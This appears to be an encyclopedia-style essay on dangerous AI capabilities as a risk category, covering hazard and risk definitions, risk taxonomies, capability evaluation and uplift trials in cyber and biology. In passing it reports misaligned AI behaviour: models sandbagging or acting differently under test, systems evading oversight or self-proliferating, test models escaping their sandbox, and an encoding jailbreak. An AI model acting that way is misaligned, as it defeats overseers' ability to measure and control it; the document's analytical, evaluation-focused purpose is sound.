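# Dangerous AI capabilities as a risk category distinct from misuse

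## Background: hazards, risks and the sorting of AI harms by cause

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could contribute to mass harm if a person misused it, the system used it to pursue its own goals, or a failure triggered it. Examples include helping an amateur make a biological weapon and breaking into the computers that run a power grid. The ability counts whether or not the system ever uses it. Some researchers, surveys and laws treat such abilities as a risk in their own right. The AI Risk Repository, MIT's database of published AI risks, lists them separately. In a late 2025 survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, 272 experts placed them among the most severe of 24 AI risks.

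Treating dangerous capabilities as their own risk category is unusual. Most schemes sort AI harms by cause, such as a malicious user or a faulty system, and a capability does not cause harm on its own. Whether it counts as a risk depends partly on how "risk" is defined.

### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazards and risks, though people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use both definitions in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace.

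A few crates of explosive in a quarry's store are a hazard from the day they arrive, and the hazard is the same wherever they are kept. The risk depends on who can reach them and what could set them off, so it matters how good the lock is, whether the workers smoke and whether the wiring is sound. It also depends on what is nearby, since a blast that would break a few windows on a moor could kill people in a town. Knowing only what is in the crates gives a fair idea of how bad the harm could be, but very little idea of how likely it is.

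The distinction between hazard and risk affects how engineers respond. Feakins and colleagues say that engineers should first try to remove the hazard. If that is impossible, they should reduce the risk by making harm less likely or less severe. For instance, a nuclear plant that needs a harmful chemical can give protective equipment to the people who handle it. Some risk always remains, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

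An AI system's abilities do not fit neatly into this vocabulary. Feakins and colleagues also use the term "hazardous event" for an event that can cause harm, and their worked example lists "CBRN capabilities" (abilities that bear on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) as one. But an ability is a standing property of a system and does not happen at a particular moment. In the example's diagram, the entry becomes "CBRN-relevant output", which is an event rather than an ability.

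The second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, has the same problem. Its glossary defines a hazard as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which seems to leave out an ability that nobody is using. The report's term "risk factor" fits better, because it covers any property or condition that can make harm more likely or more severe. Its example is poor cybersecurity, which makes it easier for criminals to get hold of an AI system. In the engineers' broader sense, an unused ability is a hazard, like the crates. It is not yet a risk under either set of definitions, because the probability of harm can't be determined from the ability alone.

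### Three schemes that sort by cause

By 2019, people usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe this division in *Thinking About Risks From AI* and argue that it leaves too much out. They describe misuse as people using AI unethically. The clearest cases are malicious, such as faking video for political disruption or using drones as mobile bombs. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a crash caused by a self-driving car misreading its surroundings.

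They object that both headings direct attention to the last link in the chain, the person who abused the technology or the machine that failed. A technology can do damage without either. For example, one reading of the First World War, which historians still dispute, holds that Europe's railways helped to cause it even though the trains ran as their builders intended. On this account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which made it harder for states that were mostly acting defensively to hold back.

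Zwetsloot and Dafoe also show that an apparent accident can have a structural cause. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

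Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, or from how existing incentives shape the use of AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the level of risk would have stayed much the same if one agent, such as the malicious user or the careless engineer, had behaved differently. If so, the risk is structural. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

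Their essay does mention abilities. One of the structural questions they want analysts to ask is whether a technology produces dual-use capabilities (abilities with both beneficial and harmful uses) that could easily spread. But the worry there is more about the spread than the ability.

A later scheme from Google DeepMind keeps the misuse and structure categories but splits up the accident category. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-authored, covers severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as an AI system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The scheme is meant to group harms that call for similar countermeasures, so it sorts them largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent.

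In misuse, the user is the adversary and instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system is the adversary and knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes involve no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent the harm.

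Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by whether the system "knows" about the harm, and they use the word broadly. A system knows about a harm, in their sense, if the reason for it lies in the model or its training, so that the system could in principle predict it. A chatbot that flatters its users because human raters rewarded flattery in training is misaligned. A chatbot that jokes about death to a user at a funeral, when nobody has told it about the funeral, has made a mistake. Outside their DeepMind paper, "misaligned" usually just means that a system acts on goals that conflict with those of its developers or users.

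The DeepMind paper's definition of misuse requires the user to go against the developer's intent, so it excludes a developer who sets out to do harm. The plainer definition, a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, includes that developer. Negligence is harder to classify. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant places unintended catastrophes caused by carelessness somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, replies that calling something an accident does not absolve anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. In that usage, which seems more practical, an accident is harm that no person intended and that came from error or failure, whoever was at fault. Some older writers also count misalignment as a kind of accident.

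Bengio and colleagues return to three categories of risk. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such as disruption of labour markets and damage to people's ability to make their own choices, arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy.

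Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" for risks that come from changes in behaviour, organisations and society "rather than directly from AI capabilities". The European Union's AI Act uses the term in nearly the opposite sense, for a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

The headings line up roughly as follows.

| What brings the harm about | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
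|---|---|---|---|
| A person means to cause it | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use |
| The system pursues something its developer did not intend | Accident | Misalignment | Malfunction |
| The system errs | Accident | Mistake | Malfunction |
| Incentives, institutions or wide adoption | Structure | Structural risk | Systemic risk |
| Nothing so far: the ability exists and has harmed nobody | No heading | No heading | No heading |

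The categories do not always match. An arms race could raise the risk of war long before AI is widely used, so it is a structural risk but not clearly a systemic one. The two more recent groups of authors also say that their headings overlap and are incomplete. Shah and colleagues say that theirs are not a categorisation, and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

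### Where an unused ability goes

Much of the harm these papers discuss has yet to happen, so the bottom row of the table does not mean that they ignore future harm. They classify it by what would cause it.

Bengio and colleagues report, for example, that in 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies were responding to an ability the models might have, not to a known attack or malfunction. The report discusses the episode under malicious use, which is reasonable because the concern is that a malicious novice would use the models.

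Other abilities could lead to harm through either a person's misuse or the AI system's own actions. The report discusses persuasion in its section on manipulation, where the main concern is people who use AI to mislead others, and again in its list of abilities that could help a system escape human control. A criminal could use skill at cyberattacks, and so could a system resisting attempts to shut it down. Shah and colleagues introduce dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model has an ability that could enable severe harm, as part of their strategy against misuse. Yet the examples they cite include tests of self-proliferation, roughly the ability of a system to spread copies of itself, which would be alarming even without a malicious user.

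In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that a misaligned AGI would pose catastrophic risks, and that an aligned one would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse because people could direct it to terrible ends. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, though they hold that alignment need not do so in principle. If they are right, reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse while leaving the underlying capability unchanged. Removing the capability would prevent both kinds of harm, but Shah and colleagues point out that many dangerous capabilities also have beneficial uses, so they try to block the misuse and keep the benefits.

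A capability can be a precondition of several kinds of harm, which raises the question of whether it is a risk of its own or only an ingredient of other risks. The report's account of loss of control favours the second view. Bengio and colleagues say that loss of control would require three things together: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity (a tendency to use those capabilities in ways that undermine control), and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. They say explicitly that capability is not enough. A model might be able to disable the software that monitors it but have no tendency to do so, or it might run in an environment where it can't reach anything of consequence.

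That argument is weaker than it first appears, because it applies to the causes as well. A would-be poisoner whose AI system knows no chemistry poses negligible AI risk, and a misaligned system that can barely finish a task is mostly a nuisance. Intent and propensity are therefore ingredients too, yet people accept misuse and misalignment as separate categories. Capability differs from them because it can be present, and testers can sometimes measure it, before anyone knows which of the other ingredients will appear. Similarly, the quarry's insurer can count the crates but can only guess about the thief and the faulty wire.

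Whether dangerous capabilities are classed as a risk in themselves or as an ingredient of other risks affects whether developers test what a model can do or focus on who is likely to use it and how it tends to behave. It also affects whether the first duty to act falls on the company that trained the model or on those who control access to it and police its use. Survey answers are ambiguous for the same reason, since an expert who rates dangerous capabilities as severe may be judging the abilities alone or including all the misuse, misalignment and failure they make possible.

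## What it means to say that a model has a capability

Nobody can list an AI model's abilities by looking inside it, so testers have to give it tasks and infer from the results what it can do. These inferences can be wrong, because a model can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure, or fail at a task it does well under other conditions.

### Reliable success if the model tried

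The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that, roughly, a model can do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". This is a conditional analysis, meaning that it explains an ability by what would happen if some condition held. We use "can" in much the same way when we say that a sleeping pianist can play the piano.

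Harding and Sharadin arrive at this definition by rejecting simpler ones. They reject the simplest, that a model has an ability if it answers one question correctly, because a program that picked words at random would occasionally be right, and nobody would say that it could do arithmetic. A model has to show the ability across a range of questions.

Defining an ability as a high score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, would mostly prevent lucky answers from counting as ability. However, most abilities have no benchmark, and some may never have one, because the test would be dangerous or because people don't know the right answers. Scores also depend on what Harding and Sharadin call background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt, the settings that control how the model picks its next word, and the software around it. In their example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from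 forgeries, and he still has this skill in a dim room, even though he may do badly there.

A better account would be that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most people in machine learning work with something like this, and their own definition keeps most of it. But they object that reliable success can be a coincidence. If a user tells a model to reply "57" to everything and then asks for 23 plus 34, the model will be right every time without doing any addition. Kevin could have memorised the label of every vase in the test. Real models also succeed for the wrong reasons. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but researchers traced much of its success to shortcuts such as checking whether the sentences shared enough words.

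The word "tried" excludes these cases without implying that the model has a will or intentions. Here, a model tries to add when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. Testers can check this by changing the question. The answer should change if they replace 23 with 24, but not if they ask for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead of "23 + 34". The model instructed to reply "57" fails the first check.

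Testers would ask the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and calculate the success rate among the rest. The model has the ability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions. If only a handful of outputs count as attempts, the success rate means little.

The definition has a known gap when a model will never try. If training were so thorough that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this and suggest a repair from the literature on human abilities, which is to ask whether the model could do something else that would result in hate speech. Philosophers have not settled the matter for humans either. Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in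 *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that newer theories, which treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, share some problems with the older conditional analysis. The gap matters less for current models, because a little further training easily undoes the training that makes them refuse.

### One hundred bus journeys

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can plan journeys from bus timetables. Each question includes the timetable for a rural district and asks for the earliest time a passenger could reach a certain village, changing buses if necessary. Each question has one right answer among the timetable's roughly fifty possible arrival times. The testers ask 100 of these questions.

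With a plain prompt and no tools, the model gets 2 right. That is no evidence of the capability, because a program picking one of fifty times at random would also get about 2 right. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, sets a minimum success rate so that lucky guesses do not count as capability.

The testers then read the wrong answers. In 60 of them, the model explained how timetables work or advised the passenger to ring the bus company. The testers discard these 60 because the model did not attempt the task. That leaves 2 successes in 40 attempts, or 5%, which is still far from reliable.

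Next, they write a better prompt, which asks for a single time and tells the model to work through the connections in order, and they let the model write and run short programs. It now gets 80 of 100 right, more than luck can explain. To rule out coincidence, they check that the answer changes when they delay a connecting bus so that the passenger misses it, and that it stays the same when they reword the question. If the model passes both checks, it has the capability on Harding and Sharadin's account, provided that 80% counts as reliable. It also had the capability when it scored 2, because the testers have changed only the background conditions. In the terms of *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), the capability was latent, meaning that prompting or adjusting the model's internal activity could bring it out. An absent capability would have required more training.

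The reliability required depends on the use. A success rate of 80% might be enough for a tourist with a free afternoon, but not for a company that sells tickets. Harding and Sharadin accept that the threshold varies and note that for some harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, success in a single situation may be a concern.

A model that answers a question correctly only 2% of the time can still be useful to someone who can check its answers. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, 100 attempts will include at least one correct answer about 87% of the time. Someone who can easily test each answer can keep trying until one works, but someone who can't won't know which answer to trust.

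It is also debatable how much of the 80% to credit to the model. Harding and Sharadin treat tools as background conditions, though they would count a very elaborate set-up as a new model. It seems fair to credit the model if it wrote the programs itself, but if the testers had connected it to a commercial journey planner, most of the credit would belong to the planner.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

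Having a capability doesn't determine how often a model will use it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. A model might be very good at deceiving people, for example when it has to bluff in a card game, but hardly ever deceive anyone in ordinary use, while another model might often try to deceive people but do it badly.

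*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities and propensities as dispositions, which a system can have without displaying them, just as a wine glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf. Testers can measure a capability by how success changes as the task gets harder, and a propensity by how behaviour changes with the incentives. To measure a model's ability to deceive, for example, they could see how its success changes as the listener becomes better informed. To measure its tendency to deceive, they could vary whether an honest answer would disappoint the user, or whether the model's instructions mention monitoring.

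The mathematics differs too. A standard formula from educational testing gives the probability of success as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With a set to 1 and ability two units above difficulty, it is 88%. More ability always helps.

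Too much of a propensity can be as bad as too little. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies a rising curve of this kind by a falling one, so that success is likely only when the propensity is within a certain range. In one example, a system that prefers red objects has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does.

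Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used easy questions, so that wrong answers would reflect a model's tendencies rather than a lack of skill. They pushed models towards one tendency or its opposite and found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. Capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either alone. These results are a good reason to measure capabilities and propensities separately. However, the traits studied (colour preference, risk aversion, introversion, and readiness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge) were mild. A tendency to deceive would probably be much harder to measure, since a deceptive model might also mislead its testers.

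The distinction also explains what safety training does. According to Harding and Sharadin, training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries to fulfil them, while its chance of success when it does try stays about the same. A refusal is therefore evidence about propensity. But on a simple test, a model that refuses and a model that can't do the task can both score zero.

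### Why a failed test is weak evidence

On the conditional analysis, one set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds is enough to establish a capability. To show that a capability is absent, testers would have to rule out all such conditions, but they can't try every prompt and every tool. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability.

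A model sometimes fails to demonstrate a capability for a trivial reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can keep track of another person's false belief. A base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer in the required format, but the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers can still show that it has the ability.

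Missing or badly designed tools can also hide an ability. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, and *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that published scores mix what the model can do with what the scaffold lets it do. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that on certain agentic tasks, how testers drew out a model's abilities mattered much more than which version of the model they used.

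A model may also do worse in a test than it could. Its training may have taught it to hold back on some subjects, or it may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Harding and Sharadin's definition handles this well in principle, since a deliberately poor answer is not an attempt to succeed. Their behavioural check is less reliable, because a model that always gave the correct sum plus one would change its answer when the numbers changed and keep it when only the wording changed, so it would look like a model that tried to add and failed. They accept that behavioural checks will sometimes be inadequate and that researchers may have to look inside the model.

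McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much scores depend on one kind of testing effort, the amount of computation a model can use on each task (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, allowed far more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than testers usually do, and let the models submit answers repeatedly.

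| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

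The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on them varied widely between models. The gains in software were small partly because the budgets were already large. HealthBench's usual budget is small, yet multiplying it by more than 600 made almost no difference. This suggests that a larger budget does not always reveal more ability, although McFadyen and colleagues caution that a different set-up might have produced larger gains on HealthBench too.

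Repeated submissions helped more when the models could check their answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without it.

The effect is larger on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. On narrow cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the most capable models. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the hardest ones first. In one simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

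AISI concludes that a score still rising when the budget runs out is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A single failure with a plain prompt is almost no evidence that the model lacks a capability, but a failure is much better evidence if the testers tried several prompts and good tools, and the score stopped improving long before the budget ran out.

### Abilities that nobody has seen

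There are also tests for dangerous abilities that nobody should run. Voudouris and colleagues note that a system could be able to work out how to make a harmful chemical without ever showing it, because no safe test would bring the ability out. They suggest testing the system on harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without pulling it apart. It is hard to know which features the two kinds of task share, and they admit that no mature theory yet identifies them.

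The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, says that tests can't yet rule out that a model has a given harmful capability. It cites a model that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users put the request in an unusual encoding. Researchers discovered this only after the model's release, but the model already had the ability, and there was already a risk that someone would find it.

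Safeguards can hide a model's ability without removing it. Harding and Sharadin consider a model behind a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output. The filtered system can't cause the harm, but the model still has the ability, and anyone who obtained the model without the filter could use it.

This is the best argument for listing dangerous capabilities as a risk before they cause harm, as the AI Risk Repository does. A register based only on incidents would miss abilities that testers had failed to find or that a filter was blocking. A lack of incidents, or a low score on a test that took little effort, is therefore a poor reason to leave an ability off the list. But the argument does not justify assuming that a model has every ability that nobody has ruled out, which would make the list endless and useless. An ability can also become available to more people without any change to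 the model. As AISI points out, the cost per token is falling, so a result that is too expensive to produce today may later be affordable.

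## What makes a capability dangerous

Most of a model's capabilities, such as planning bus journeys, translating recipes and correcting spelling, are not considered risks, even though a criminal might find a use for any of them. Some further test is needed to separate dangerous capabilities from the rest. Researchers have proposed several tests but disagree about whether to consider only the model or also who might use it and what obstacles that person would still face.

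### Nine abilities that could serve extreme harm

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defines extreme risks by the size of the harm, for example tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption as serious as a war between states. It then gives an incomplete list, described as such, of nine capabilities that could help cause such harm.

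| Capability | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find weaknesses in computer systems, exploit them and avoid detection |
| Deception | Construct believable lies, predict their effect and keep track of what to withhold |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs and talk them into things they would not otherwise do |
| Political strategy | Plan how someone could gain and use political influence |
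| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help to build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them to obstacles |
| AI development | Build new AI systems or adapt existing ones, including dangerous ones |
| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under test or in real use, and draw on facts about itself |
| Self-proliferation | Escape its local environment, earn money and buy computing power to run other AI systems |

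Most of the capabilities on Shevlane and colleagues' list are useful for attacking or influencing people. Situational awareness is included because it would help a misaligned system evade human oversight. The list leaves out many generally useful abilities, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, although most harmful plans would need them. It is hard to separate dangerous abilities from generally useful ones. Long-horizon planning is about as general as an ability can be, but it is on the list, presumably because it could allow a system to combine the other abilities in a large operation.

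The list covers only capabilities, which are half of what they want developers to test. Capability evaluations check whether a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations check whether it has a propensity to do so. The *Singapore Consensus* later combined the two into a single research area, "dangerous capability and propensity assessment".

As a heuristic for judging a whole model, Shevlane and colleagues say developers should treat it as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse, misalignment or both. Developers don't have to estimate how likely misuse or misalignment is, so in safety engineers' terms the heuristic identifies a hazard rather than a risk. Releasing a highly dangerous model would require very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that it behaves as intended.

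The heuristic applies to the combination of abilities, so a model with situational awareness and little else would be judged safe. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities, but they add that the user, hired workers or another AI system can sometimes supply a missing one. This complicates the heuristic more than they acknowledge, because the heuristic doesn't specify which user to assume. A model that can fill one gap in a virologist's knowledge may be sufficient for extreme harm if the virologist supplies everything else, but it is far from sufficient for a novice.

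Shevlane and colleagues also set aside two kinds of risk. One is structural risk, which depends so heavily on forces outside the model that testing the model reveals little about it. The other is the risk from models that do important tasks badly, for which ordinary accuracy tests already exist. A model that misread scans throughout a national health service could kill many people without having any of the nine capabilities. These exclusions make sense in a paper about new tests, but they mean the list doesn't cover every way AI could cause mass harm.

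### Severe risks to public safety

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "dangerous capabilities" to help decide which models governments should regulate. It defines frontier AI models as highly capable general models that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The harm could be significant physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, and it could result from deliberate misuse or an accident.

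They give four examples:

- enabling a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- producing and spreading highly persuasive, personalised disinformation with little instruction from the user
- using unprecedented cyber-offence to cause catastrophic harm
- evading human control through deception

The first example mentions a type of user, so a model that could help only experts make such weapons would not fit it. The general definition might still cover that model.

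The word "could" in the definition is deliberate, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and developers may not notice them. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want some rules to apply before anyone knows whether a model has such capabilities. In 2023, the models then in use did not appear to them to pose severe risks of this kind, but they thought regulators should assume the next generation might.

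Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow systems from their definition, even very dangerous ones. They cite researchers who used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues accept that a narrow system like this can have capabilities dangerous enough to regulate, but exclude it because they think more targeted rules would suit it better.

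Under one definition, a capability is dangerous if it could pose a severe risk. This is close to circular, because it sets the level of harm but gives testers no way to tell whether a particular ability reaches it. Its proponents admit that it is unclear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous" and that the definition is too imprecise for a regulation.

### Uplift and the barriers that remain

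Uplift is how much closer a system brings an actor to a harmful outcome than the tools the actor already had. Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses this comparison to define danger in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (August 2026). Under this definition, a capability is dangerous only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", however impressive it is. It is significantly dangerous if it lets more people cause the harm, or lets people cause it much faster, on a larger scale, more reliably or with less risk of discovery.

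The post illustrates this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point where a harmful outcome becomes feasible, and the ladder is everything an actor can use to reach it, such as money, expertise, materials and access. A state laboratory starts near the top and a novice near the bottom. AI can add rungs by writing code, finding out why an experiment failed or explaining how to enrich uranium, but it can't supply the uranium.

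How much danger an AI capability adds depends on the other steps a harmful project requires. Suppose a project has three independent steps, and a novice has a 10% chance of making a workable plan, a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work and a 20% chance of getting the materials. The chance of completing all three is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.1%. If an AI system raises the chance of a workable plan to 34%, the total rises to 0.34%, or about 1 in 300. If the novice has no way to get the materials, the total stays at zero however good the plan is.

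An expert might start with chances of 90%, 50% and 50%, which makes 22.5% overall. Raising the first to 98% brings the total to 24.5%. The novice's chance has more than tripled while the expert's has grown by less than a tenth, but the expert has gained 2 percentage points and the novice only a quarter of a point. Novices far outnumber experts, so which gain adds more risk depends on how many people in each group want to do harm, and testing the model can't measure that.

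*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, uses "capability uplift" differently, to mean the ability of AI systems to do complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise. This definition describes the system rather than a comparison, but the review also distinguishes between users. Experts in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

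Shevlane and colleagues disagree with CSIS about how much to specify before calling an ability dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues look at the model and assume misuse or misalignment. On CSIS's uplift view, whether an ability is dangerous depends on who is using it. An ability can also become dangerous without any change to the model, for example if a supplier of laboratory materials stops checking its customers. The two views are closer than they seem, because an ability "sufficient for extreme harm" must be sufficient for somebody, but they still give different answers in some cases.

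### Cyber-offence

Cyber-offence is dangerous on both views. Network attacks take place almost entirely on computers, so a model with the skill faces few physical barriers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that the best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from less than 9% in late 2023. In 2025 the institute tested the first model to complete any of its expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. CSIS recounts that by July 2026, OpenAI models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

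The amount of uplift depends on the user. An untrained criminal gains a skill, while an intelligence service with its own hackers mainly gains speed and scale. Both count as uplift under the CSIS definition. To measure how much the danger had grown, a tester would need to compare what each could do with and without the model, which a cyber benchmark score does not show.

### Two trials of viral laboratory work

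The two views differ on viral laboratory work. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Shevlane and colleagues count actionable instructions for building a biological weapon as weapons acquisition, so a model that could write them would have a dangerous capability. On the uplift view, it also matters whether a person who follows the instructions gets further than they would without them.

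Researchers can test how much an AI model adds to people's abilities by giving one group the model and another group only the internet. An early trial, in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, found effects too small to be statistically significant. OpenAI also noted that access to information is not enough to create a biological threat.

A later trial found a large effect, but it measured written work. The AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write protocols, or step-by-step experimental instructions, for recovering a virus from genetic material. The group that used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute scores feasibility out of ten, and a score below five means that the protocol is missing something essential. It has also checked selected protocols in a laboratory.

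Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be about 34%, the same change as in the novice's planning step above. If 50% had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be about 82%. The institute's account of the trial gives only the ratio, without the success rates, the number of participants or the names of the models, so the result is hard to weigh. The full report covers models released up to October 2025.

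The other trial, reported by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, took place in a laboratory. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core of that process: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

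The AI group could use Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added during the trial. The researchers had the models' safety classifiers switched off, which are filters that block dangerous answers.

| Success rate | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, as the researchers assumed in planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
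| Core tasks, as experts and forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, participants who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks, so AI had no significant effect on the main outcome. The groups differed significantly on the task of growing cells only among those who attended regularly.

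The main result is weak evidence against a modest effect. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is better evidence against an effect on laboratory work as large as the 4.7-fold effect that the AI Security Institute found for writing. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

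The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials, or combine the tasks into one project. It may also have understated what the models could do, because it measured their ability together with the users' skill at drawing it out, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Righetti, who co-authored the trial, says in his METR post that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, but that it directly addresses only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, similarly cautions in its guidance on uplift studies that no single study can answer every question about a threat.

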